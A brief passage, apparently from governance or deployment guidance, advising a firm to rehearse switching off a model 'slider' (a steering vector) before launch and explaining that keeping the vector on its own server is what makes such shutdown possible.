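The firm should practise switching the slider off before launch, so that staff know who may do it and that it works. The firm can do this because it keeps the vector on its server. If it had sent the vector to customers who run the model themselves, it could only ask them to stop using it.
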